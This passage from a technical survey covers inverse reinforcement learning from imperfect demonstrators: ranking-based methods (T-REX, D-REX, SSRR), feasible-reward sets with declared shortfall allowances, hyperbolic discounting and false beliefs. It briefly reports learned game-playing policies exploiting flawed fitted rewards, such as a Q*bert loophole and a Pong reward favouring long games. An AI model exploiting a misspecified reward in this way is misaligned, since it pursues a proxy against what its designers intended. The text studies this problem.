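Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from programs that were still learning a task, and ranked them by true score. In a simulated half-cheetah task, they trained a program with T-REX on the nine worst demonstrations. It travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations and 199 for a program trained on the true reward. On the ant task, however, the program trained with T-REX travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

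They also ran tests on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. In a second version of the test, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch pairs of videos and say which showed better play. Six workers judged each pair, and they used the majority view. The table gives the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
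|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. Copying behaviour and standard inverse reinforcement learning did not match this result in 2019. But a high score doesn't prove that the reward was right. On Q*bert, the fitted reward tracked the true score poorly, and the program did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge. On Pong, the fitted reward favoured long games over wins.

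With the workers' rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. The proportion of correct judgements doesn't explain which five, since T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider with 63 per cent correct but failed in Pong with 80 per cent. In a separate test on a hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent of wrongly ordered pairs. The researchers created those errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking, so the result may not hold for a judge who errs consistently in one direction.

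### D-REX

Ranking is tedious, and nobody may be available to rank old recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At level $\eta$, it takes a random action with probability $\eta$ and otherwise acts as it learned to.
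3. Rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward with the T-REX loss, and train a new policy on it.

Features that become rarer as the noise increases get a positive reward, and features that become more common get a negative one. A feature that is equally common at all noise levels gets none.

All this assumes that noise makes the copy worse. Suppose the copy takes the best of $m$ actions with probability $q$. With noise, that probability becomes

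$$(1-\eta)\,q + \frac{\eta}{m},$$

which falls as $\eta$ rises only if $q$ is greater than $1/m$. The copy must therefore choose better than chance. The cyclist who feared a flood has a $q$ of zero at home. Random actions would sometimes send her along the river, which is the better route, but D-REX would rank those rides lower and learn to avoid the river. Noise can expose carelessness because carelessness resembles noise. It can't expose a consistent mistake.

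Brown and colleagues prove that adding more noise to the copy of the demonstrator makes it take more bad actions with high probability, assuming that the copy is equally good in every state and has many actions to choose from. They also found that performance declined nearly steadily as noise increased on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were again partly trained programs.

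D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. The gain was 77 per cent for the hopper and 418 per cent for the half-cheetah. The average gain on the Atari games was 39 per cent, excluding Q*bert, where the program exploited a known loophole.

### When a learner can beat its demonstrators

The same paper gives a sufficient condition. Let the fitted reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and let it differ from the true reward by at most $e$ in any state. Let $J$ be the expected return under the true reward, $\pi^*$ the optimal policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned one, and $\mu$ the feature expectations. The learned policy beats the demonstrations' average return $J(\mathcal D)$ if

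$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) \;>\; \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how much the demonstrators lose, and the right side limits how much the learner can lose. The right side doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so the proof also covers the best demonstration if we put its return in place of the average.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward error of up to 0.05 per state, the last term is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 10, so the demonstrators must lose at least a tenth of the largest possible return for the condition to hold. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat if the fitted reward is accurate, but a researcher can't use the condition to check that accuracy, because computing $e$ requires the true reward.

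Rankings improve the accuracy of the inferred reward because each comparison rules out the rewards that disagree with it. Under simplifying assumptions, a comparison chosen at random from all possible comparisons rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would rule out about 99 per cent. D-REX's comparisons, however, all come from noisy versions of one policy, and Brown and colleagues describe this only as a heuristic substitute for random comparisons.

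### What later work changed

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their sizes. Suppose it compares three trajectories with returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from the least noisy to the noisiest. If we hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed, the loss is lowest when $r_1 - r_2$ equals $r_2 - r_3$, which places $r_2$ exactly halfway. This is true whether the middle trajectory had 50 per cent noise or 1 per cent. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, raised this objection and measured how performance really declines in ten simulated tasks. It followed an S-shaped curve,

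$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0,$$

which explained 99.6 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 per cent for D-REX's assumption.

SSRR first runs an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits a four-parameter curve relating noise level to return. It then fits a new reward so that each trajectory's return matches the curve at its noise level.

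On the half-cheetah, hopper and ant, SSRR's reward had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward. D-REX's correlations were 0.85 on the half-cheetah and 0.62 on the ant, but the paper gives its hopper figure as 0.80 in the introduction and −0.02 in the results, so the size of SSRR's advantage there is uncertain. Policies trained on SSRR's reward improved on the demonstrations by 163, 192 and 141 per cent, compared with 49, 89 and 39 per cent for D-REX. A real robot learned a table-tennis stroke with 40 per cent more topspin than its human teacher's. But the curve's height and slope come from the rough reward, so a mistake shared by all the demonstrations would carry over into the final reward.

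A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), the same researchers criticised their own use of noise. They pointed out that a random action does great harm in some states and none in others, and that noisy copies of a policy cover only a small part of the ways to do badly. When they degraded the policy systematically instead, they obtained rewards that were at least as accurate. Pan and colleagues add that D-REX initially treats all the demonstrations as equally good, and that noise may not always lower performance in complex tasks.

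### Stating how bad each demonstrator can be

A ranking says who is better but not how good anyone is. Kim and colleagues start from an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss. They describe her behaviour by her occupancy $d_k(s,a)$, the discounted share of her time that she spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1. If we write a reward function as a list of numbers $r$, her normalised return is $r \cdot d_k$, and her shortfall is

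$$\text{Shortfall}(r, d_k) = \max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k,$$

where the maximum is over all occupancies that some policy can produce. For each demonstrator, someone declares an allowed shortfall $\epsilon_k$. A reward function is feasible if no demonstrator's shortfall under it exceeds her allowance. So each demonstrator defines a feasible reward set of her own, and the method keeps only the rewards that lie in all of these sets.

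Finding the maximum would normally mean solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The researchers avoid this by letting a value function $v$ vary along with $r$, subject to

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for all } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\cdot v - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for all } k,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The first condition ensures that $v$ is at least the optimal value, and the second that even this value exceeds no demonstrator's return by more than her allowance. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the whole set. To give the allowances a fixed scale, rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1.

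### An example with three actions

In a simple example, a single state has actions a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Two demonstrators each play a 70 per cent of the time. For the other 30 per cent, Demonstrator 1 plays b and Demonstrator 2 plays c. Both therefore average 0.3 less reward than an optimal demonstrator, and their declared allowance is also 0.3.

| Reward for (a, b, c) | Shortfall of demonstrator 1 | Shortfall of demonstrator 2 | Feasible at 0.3? |
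|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| (0.3, 0.7, 0) | 0.28 | 0.49 | No |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (1/21, 10/21, 10/21) | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |

In the second row, b is the best action, worth 0.7. Demonstrator 1 earns $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and passes. Demonstrator 2 never plays b, earns 0.21, and fails. Neither is close to perfect, but their demonstrations together exclude this reward, which Demonstrator 1's alone would allow.

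Giving every action the same reward passes any test of this kind, just as zero reward made every route optimal for the cyclist, because an allowance limits how much better the alternatives can be but never requires one action to be better than another. The last row is more worrying because action a is nearly worthless there, yet both demonstrators still pass, since each also plays one of the two good actions.

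Declaring too small an allowance can exclude the true reward from the set, as happens if someone declares 0.1 for both demonstrators. All the method's guarantees assume that the true reward stays in the set, so each allowance must be at least as large as that demonstrator's real shortfall.

Many rewards usually remain feasible, so the method has to select one. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a clearly worse baseline policy, such as random choice. In the example, the demonstrators on average play a, b and c 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the time. They play a more often than random choice would, and b and c less often, so the rule puts as much reward on a as it can and selects (1, 0, 0). With the allowance wrongly set to 0.1, it selects (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). Action a still has the highest reward, but b and c now appear to be worth 40 per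 cent as much as a.

### When another demonstrator shrinks the set

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of feasible rewards, because each reward must pass one more test. The set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's allowance is less than her largest shortfall under any reward in it. Among the rewards feasible with demonstrator 1 alone, (2/7, 5/7, 0) gives demonstrator 2 the largest shortfall, 0.51, so any allowance below 0.51 for her rules out at least that reward.

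Checking this condition means searching the whole set, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler one. The set shrinks if

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal Z|},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the newcomer's allowance, $\alpha$ is the share of time she spends on state–action pairs that nobody has tried before, and $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of pairs that somebody has. Here demonstrator 2 spends 0.3 of her time on c, and demonstrator 1 has tried two actions, so the threshold is 0.15. Her honest allowance of 0.3 fails this test although she does shrink the set. The simple condition favours skilled newcomers who do something new.

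Poiani and colleagues had already studied an easier case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), where one demonstrator is optimal and others are not. They showed that the suboptimal demonstrators can make the feasible set of rewards much smaller. For instance, if an optimal cyclist takes the river route and a second cyclist takes the road, and we know that the second loses at most 1, then the river route is better by at most 1.

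### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues have no optimal demonstrator, so they measure how close the joint set of rewards comes to the set an optimal demonstrator would have produced. The gap is the largest amount by which $d^*$, the occupancy of the truly optimal policy, falls short of optimal under any reward in the joint set. If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every reward in that set.

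The first theorem says that

$$\text{Gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\,\|d - d^*\|_1 + \epsilon\,\big\},$$

where $d$ is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies and $\epsilon$ is the same average of their allowances. The proof first shows that an average demonstrator can't fall short by more than the average allowance. Moving from $d$ to $d^*$ then changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1.

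In the three-action example, every average of the two demonstrators plays action a 70 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.6 and the bound is 0.9, but the true worst-case gap is 0.43, which occurs under the reward (1/21, 10/21, 10/21). Demonstrator 1 alone gives the same gap, so adding demonstrator 2 shrinks the set of possible rewards without reducing the worst-case gap. If both demonstrators played a 95 per cent of the time, with allowances of 0.05, the bound would fall to 0.15.

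The second theorem doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a wrong reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than $\delta$. Demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $\tilde r$ has two parts:

$$\text{Shortfall}(\tilde r, d_k) = \text{Shortfall}(\tilde r, d^*) + \tilde r\cdot(d^* - d_k).$$

The first part is more than $\delta$, so if the second is at least $\epsilon_k - \delta$, the total exceeds her allowance and $\tilde r$ is excluded. By the theorem, the gap is at most $\delta$ if, for every such wrong reward, some demonstrator excludes it in this way and her allowance is tight, meaning that she comes within $\delta$ of using it up under some reward that makes the optimal policy optimal. A finite number of demonstrators can satisfy both conditions, but a researcher can't check them without knowing the optimal policy.

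### The case against maximum entropy and rankings

Kim and colleagues prove that two older approaches can remain badly wrong on data for which the paper's own first bound is arbitrarily small. In their example for maximum entropy, the first of two actions is better. One good demonstrator nearly always chooses it, while many bad ones always choose the second. With an allowance of 1, the bad demonstrators exclude no rewards, and the good one keeps the feasible set close to the truth. Maximum-entropy fitting with a fixed positive beta for each demonstrator infers that the second action is better once there are enough bad demonstrators.

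Suppose the good demonstrator chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time and has an allowance of 0.1, and there are nine bad demonstrators. No feasible reward favours the second action by more than 0.11. Maximum entropy with every beta set to 1 infers a reward that favours it by 1, the most the scale allows. Estimating the betas, as IRLEED does, would not help if all the demonstrators share one reward, because the nine bad ones would look perfectly reliable. Setting the bad demonstrators' betas to zero would help, but that uses the same outside knowledge as the allowances.

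The ranking example is less convincing. It has a good demonstrator who always plays the best action, two mediocre ones who mostly play the second-best, and a bad one who plays the worst. The ranking loss includes only the three comparisons with the bad demonstrator. Two of them support the second-best action, so the fitted reward goes entirely to that action. But a judge who can rank the good demonstrator above the bad one can presumably rank her above the mediocre ones too, and adding those two comparisons moves all the reward to the best action. The example also favors the feasible-set method, because the good demonstrator's declared allowance is zero, which identifies her as optimal.

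Rankings are sometimes incomplete in practice, because demonstrators may be good at different things, and two with equal losses have no order. Allowances can still describe these demonstrators, and comparisons can supplement the allowances when available. If demonstrator 1 beats demonstrator 2 by at least 0.2, and demonstrator 2 beats demonstrator 3 by at least 0.1, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3, which rules out equal rewards.

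### The grid world and the language model

The grid world had 400 squares, a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each leading from one square to another. In the first test, demonstrator $k$ knew $k$ of the portals, so each demonstrator was better than the one before. In the second, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Demonstrators ignored the portals they didn't know and otherwise took the best route. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and declared an allowance of 0.1 for everyone. The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

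| Test | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting, because the method combined 20 poor demonstrators into a reward whose best policy is nearly optimal. However, maximum entropy had to use a beta of 1 for every demonstrator, even when skill ranged from one portal to 20. The measure is also lenient, since a reward equal everywhere would score a perfect zero. The selection rule avoids that reward, but the scores don't measure how closely the learned reward resembles the true one.

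In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. A solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers counted how often the model scored the correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7 per cent of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent when trained on all five. With maximum entropy, the average was 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

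Part of this advantage probably comes from the baseline. The feasible-set method compared the demonstrators with solutions that had "unknown" at every step, so its training signal penalized the demonstrators' characteristic mistake. Maximum entropy had no such baseline, and "unknown" was the most common tool name in its data.

### Where trustworthy rankings and bounds come from

People can sometimes rank trajectories correctly even when they would plan them badly. The cyclist who fears a flood, or who looks only one leg ahead, plans badly. When she is shown two completed rides, she can see that the river path was dry and ended well, and she may rank the rides correctly. But if she undervalues the last leg because she is impatient, she may also undervalue it when she ranks the rides. When the judge and the demonstrators share a bias, the reward inferred from the rankings will have it too.

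If demonstrators improve with practice, their recordings can be ranked by date instead of by a judge. Brown and colleagues ranked a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest and ran T-REX on that order. The half-cheetah travelled 51.4 units, slightly farther than with the true ranking, but the hopper travelled 10.7 instead of 15.1. The test was favourable because the program was training on the true reward. People also pick up bad habits, and ranking by date would then place demonstrations with those habits above earlier ones without them.

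Allowances are harder to supply than rankings because someone has to state them as numbers on a scale that few people could use. In Kim and colleagues' theory, rewards add up to 1 over all state–action pairs. The grid world has 2,000 pairs, so the average reward is 0.0005, and whether a shortfall is large depends on the size of the grid as well as on the demonstrator.

Even with accurate allowances, a mistake shared by all the demonstrators can still lead to the wrong choice of reward. Suppose every demonstrator plays a 45 per cent of the time and b 55 per cent, when only a is worth anything. Their true shortfall is 0.55, and with that allowance the true reward stays in the set. But the selection rule compares the demonstrators with random choice, and by that comparison they favour b more than a, so it returns (0, 1, 0), which rewards only b. Maximum entropy would favour b too.

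When the allowances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. They could measure performance in their experiments because they had built the tasks and knew the right answers. With real demonstrators, someone must first decide which behaviour is good, and that judgement already contains part of the reward the method is supposed to infer.

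## Modelling known biases: impatience and false beliefs

A researcher without trustworthy rankings or allowances may still know how people tend to go wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied impatience and false beliefs for decades and can write both as formulas. If we build a known bias into the planner, we no longer have to treat every bad choice as evidence of a strange preference. For example, a cyclist may avoid the river because the last leg seems too far off, even though she values it at 10.

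### A snack on the way to a meal

The examples so far have mostly used exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. An exponential discounter can be very impatient but, unlike real people, she never changes her mind merely because time has passed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the 100. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal by dividing a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets how steeply the reward's value falls.

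Suppose a walker with a $k$ of 1 wants lunch. A snack worth 6 is 3 steps away. A meal worth 11 is 5 steps away, on a road that passes the door of the snack shop. A detour to the meal avoids the shop but takes 6 steps.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Snack | 6/4 = 1.50 | 6/1 = 6 |
| Meal by the road | 11/6 = 1.83 | 11/3 = 3.67 |
| Meal by the detour | 11/7 = 1.57 | – |

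The walker prefers the meal at the start but the snack once she is at the door. A naive planner assumes that her preference won't change, so she takes the road to get the meal and ends up buying the snack. A sophisticated planner knows that she would buy the snack if she took the road. That outcome is worth 1.50 to her now, so she takes the detour, which is worth 1.57. An exponential discounter would compare 6 with $11\gamma^2$ at every point on the way to the shop and would never reverse her choice.

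### What the route reveals

We would conclude from the naive walker's purchase alone that she prefers the snack to the meal. Her route doesn't help on this map, because the same path leads to both. But suppose a second shop, 3 steps away in another direction, sells a slightly better snack worth 7. Anyone who wanted a snack from the outset would go there. The naive walker values that snack at 7/4 = 1.75, less than the meal's 1.83, so she heads for the meal and then gives in to the worse snack. No exponential discounter who knew about both shops and shared her tastes would do that.

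Her route also puts bounds on how much she values the meal. Let $m$ be the value of the meal and $s$ the value of the snack on the road, and suppose we know that the better snack is worth $\tfrac{7}{6}s$. She passed up the better snack, so $m/6 > \tfrac{7}{6}s/4$, and the meal is worth more than 1.75 times the snack on the road. She gave in and bought that snack at the door, so $s > m/3$, and the meal is worth less than 3 times the snack. If we had only counted her purchases, we would have ranked the snack above the meal.

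The sophisticated walker's purchase hides the temptation instead. She eats the meal, and only the extra step shows that she was avoiding something. With just the original shop on the map, she takes the detour when it is better than ending up with the snack and when she would not have resisted at the door. For any $k$, these two conditions give

$$\frac{1+6k}{1+3k} \;<\; \frac{m}{s} \;<\; 1+2k.$$

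| $k$ | Value of the meal, relative to the snack, that explains the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.43 to 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 to 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 to 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.86 to 5.00 |

The detour is possible only if $k$ is above 1/6, and the meal must then be worth at least a third more than the snack. Within these bounds, we can't distinguish a steep discounter who loves the meal from a milder one who likes it moderately. We have also assumed that walking is worth nothing in itself. If the walker simply enjoys the scenery on the detour, we don't need temptation to explain her route.

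### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. Their agent makes Boltzmann choices, but her values depend on how far in the future she imagines herself choosing. Writing $d$ for that delay and $U$ for her utility, we have

$$\pi(a\mid s,d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a)}, \qquad \mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

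Both planners set the delay $d$ to zero when they choose an action, and they differ only in how they predict their next action $a'$. The naive planner draws it from $\pi(\cdot\mid s',d+1)$, and the sophisticated planner from $\pi(\cdot\mid s',0)$. When the naive walker imagines the shop door, she still applies a delay of 3 and compares 1.50 with 1.83. The sophisticated walker applies a delay of zero and compares 6 with 3.67, as she will when she gets there.

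The agent may also be wrong about the world. She has a probability for each way the world might be, such as whether a noodle shop is open, and she updates it by Bayes' rule when she observes something. A complete description $\theta$ of the agent therefore consists of her utilities, her initial beliefs, her $k$, her beta, and whether she is time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. The method scores every description by

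$$P(\theta\mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The researchers gave each component a uniform prior between fixed limits, divided the continuous components into a grid, and computed the posterior by enumeration. This method is exact for the grid but practical only for small problems.

One test of the method uses a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting close up even when they are the worse choice overall. In one episode, the agent walks towards the café, turns off near the end and eats at the donut branch farther from her starting point. Two explanations have the highest posterior probability: her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the café only slightly more than donuts.

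In another episode, the agent reaches the café by a long route that avoids the donuts. She could be a sophisticated planner, but if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have been heading for noodles and found out only when she arrived. Her beliefs and tastes are then correlated in the posterior. She probably likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but her route is no evidence about whether she likes them if she thought it was closed.

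In the most striking case, the agent eats donuts in two episodes and goes to the café in a third. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and attributes the café visit to noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely.

### Comparison with people's own judgements

An imaginary diner has no true preferences to check the model's inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with people's inferences. In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two single episodes, after two earlier ones in which the agent had gone efficiently to the café. They knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

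In the second experiment, people saw no earlier episodes and didn't know whether the agent was well informed. The researchers asked 31 people to explain the naive route and 40 to explain the sophisticated one in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. This time, people gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation. The model also ranked both above temptation, because temptation explains the routes only for a narrow range of utilities. In the lunch example, if every pair of values between 0 and 10 is equally likely and $k$ is 1, the sophisticated walker takes the detour for only about 12 per cent of pairs.

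In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 54 per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59 but is weak evidence of agreement. The paper gives a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 points, but with one answer from each of 50 people it should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result does show that many people don't simply count purchases.

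People's agreement with the model doesn't show that either is right. If observers see temptation too readily in other people's choices, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Other explanations of the same impatience

The route was informative because we knew the map and assumed fixed tastes. Without such knowledge, impatience can be impossible to detect. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study someone who can complete a task on any day before a deadline. The net benefit of doing so is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. Her present bias takes a simpler form, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies all future rewards by one extra factor. They prove that her chance of completing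 the task on a given day, if she hasn't already, rises towards the deadline. But any rising pattern fits any degree of present bias if we choose a suitable distribution of benefits, whether she is sophisticated or fully naive. We therefore can't conclude from last-minute tax returns alone that people procrastinate against their own wishes.

Economists can infer more by assuming that some observed variable affects future rewards but not current ones. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2020) studies purchases of insecticide-treated bed nets and gives conditions for estimating how many people in a mixed population are of each type.

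Another approach is to offer commitments and see who accepts, since in standard models only sophisticated planners want to restrict their future choices. This is difficult in practice. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment in which few borrowers chose a structured repayment plan, although the plan also benefited those who would not have chosen it. Naive present bias would explain both findings. However, a survey measure of present bias, which the researchers note has known limitations, did not predict who chose the plan and could not separate naive borrowers from sophisticated ones.

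Temptation may not come from discounting. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* gives the agent two reward functions, an impulsive one that favours donuts and a deliberate one that favours kale. The agent maximises the deliberate reward minus a penalty for overriding the impulse. In a simulated grid world, a standard method inferred that the agent liked donuts, since it ate them whenever it started nearby. A correctly specified two-system model found that only the impulsive reward favoured them. The model again has naive and sophisticated versions, which differ in whether the impulsive side anticipates later self-control. Fitting the naive version to sophisticated behaviour gave the wrong preferences, but fitting the sophisticated version to naive behaviour still ranked them correctly.

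These accounts can differ on what would help the person. Economists usually judge a present-biased person's choices by her long-run preferences, so the naive walker made a mistake at the shop door. But *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that a fully naive agent is a limiting case of one with time-consistent preferences whose discounting varies at random and who is certain she will be patient later. The walker behaves the same way in either case, but time-consistent preferences seem to call for a different standard of welfare, by which buying the snack need not be a mistake.

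### What stays ambiguous when discounting is known

Even if we know exactly how a demonstrator discounts and have unlimited data, we may not be able to recover enough of her reward to advise her. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for naive and sophisticated planners, and for resolute planners, who stick to the plan they made at the start.

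Their example is a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising a step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With a $k$ of 1, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ at the start. Once the planner has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$. The resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive one joins but does not exercise, and the sophisticated one never joins. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

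The researchers then add Boltzmann noise to each planner and prove that naive or sophisticated behaviour determines the reward up to a form of potential-based shaping. We can still shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, but we now have to calculate those values with the demonstrator's own discounting. For an exponential discounter, this ambiguity was harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stayed the same. For a hyperbolic discounter, it can leave us unable to tell which choice would be best for a more patient version of the demonstrator.

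Take the impatient cyclist, who gives the next leg a weight of one half, as hyperbolic discounting does at a $k$ of 1. The road is worth 8. Two different rewards for the river explain her behaviour equally well:

| River reward, first leg | River reward, second leg | Value to her | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With either reward, she takes the road on 95 per cent of days at beta 1, so observing more rides won't show which reward is correct. But if we want to recommend the route she would choose with a patient discount factor of 0.9, we need to know, because the first reward favours the river and the second favours the road.

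Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in almost every environment where episodes have a limited length. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at $\gamma$, unless $\gamma$ equals the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away. The problem therefore also affects an exponential discounter if we plan for her with a different discount factor. It is harder to avoid with hyperbolic discounting, because no single $\gamma$ matches the curve at every delay. For example, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives the right weight after one step, but after two steps it gives a quarter instead of a third. Skalse and Abate also prove that such a mismatch at a longer delay is enough to cause the same ambiguity in some environments.

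Evans and colleagues could still infer something about how much the agent valued the café because they allowed rewards only at restaurants. The same kind of assumption would help with the cyclist. If setting off along the river is worth nothing in itself, the second row of the table is impossible and the river is best for a patient planner. The researcher has to justify that assumption from outside the data.

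Estimating the discount function is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) estimates its parameters from recorded decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers one shared reward from experts who each have an unknown discount factor. But the ambiguity in the cyclist's case remains even when we know her discount function exactly.

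### Inferring a false model of the environment

A person's false beliefs about what actions do can also distort the inferred reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which moving left from the leftmost cell of a grid achieves nothing and reduces reward, but a person with a wrong model of the grid thinks the move is worthwhile. A learner that assumes her model is correct infers that the move itself is highly rewarding.

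In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoid this by estimating the beliefs first. They observe someone on several training tasks with known rewards and look for the believed transition probabilities $\hat P$ that best explain her actions. For each task, her values must satisfy the soft Bellman equations, with $\hat P$ in place of the real transition probabilities.

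Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes the transition probabilities as known and solves for the reward. Here the algorithm is given the rewards and estimates $\hat P$. It adjusts $\hat P$ and the values together to make the recorded actions probable, with a penalty for violating the equations. It can then use the estimated $\hat P$ to infer rewards on new tasks.

One training task is not enough to infer someone's beliefs. If she has a single target, we can explain anything she does by supposing that she expects each action to take her straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs must explain different behaviour. A second safeguard is to allow only beliefs in which each action leads to a place that some action could really reach. This restriction helped in simulations where the beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects where the errors varied from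 place to place.

In one experiment, a simulated user in a 7-by-7 grid had the buttons mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move her down. Maximum-causal-entropy fitting failed to recover her rewards when it assumed that she understood the buttons, but recovered them accurately when it used her beliefs as estimated from training tasks with known rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. The known rewards on the training tasks provide information that behaviour alone does not.

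### The lunar-lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether real people hold false beliefs of this kind. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, at one of nine sites. Each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. The players' estimated beliefs matched a game that ran more slowly than the real one and had weaker forces. Players acted as though they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed.

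The assistance used these beliefs to work out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to that result under the real physics. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

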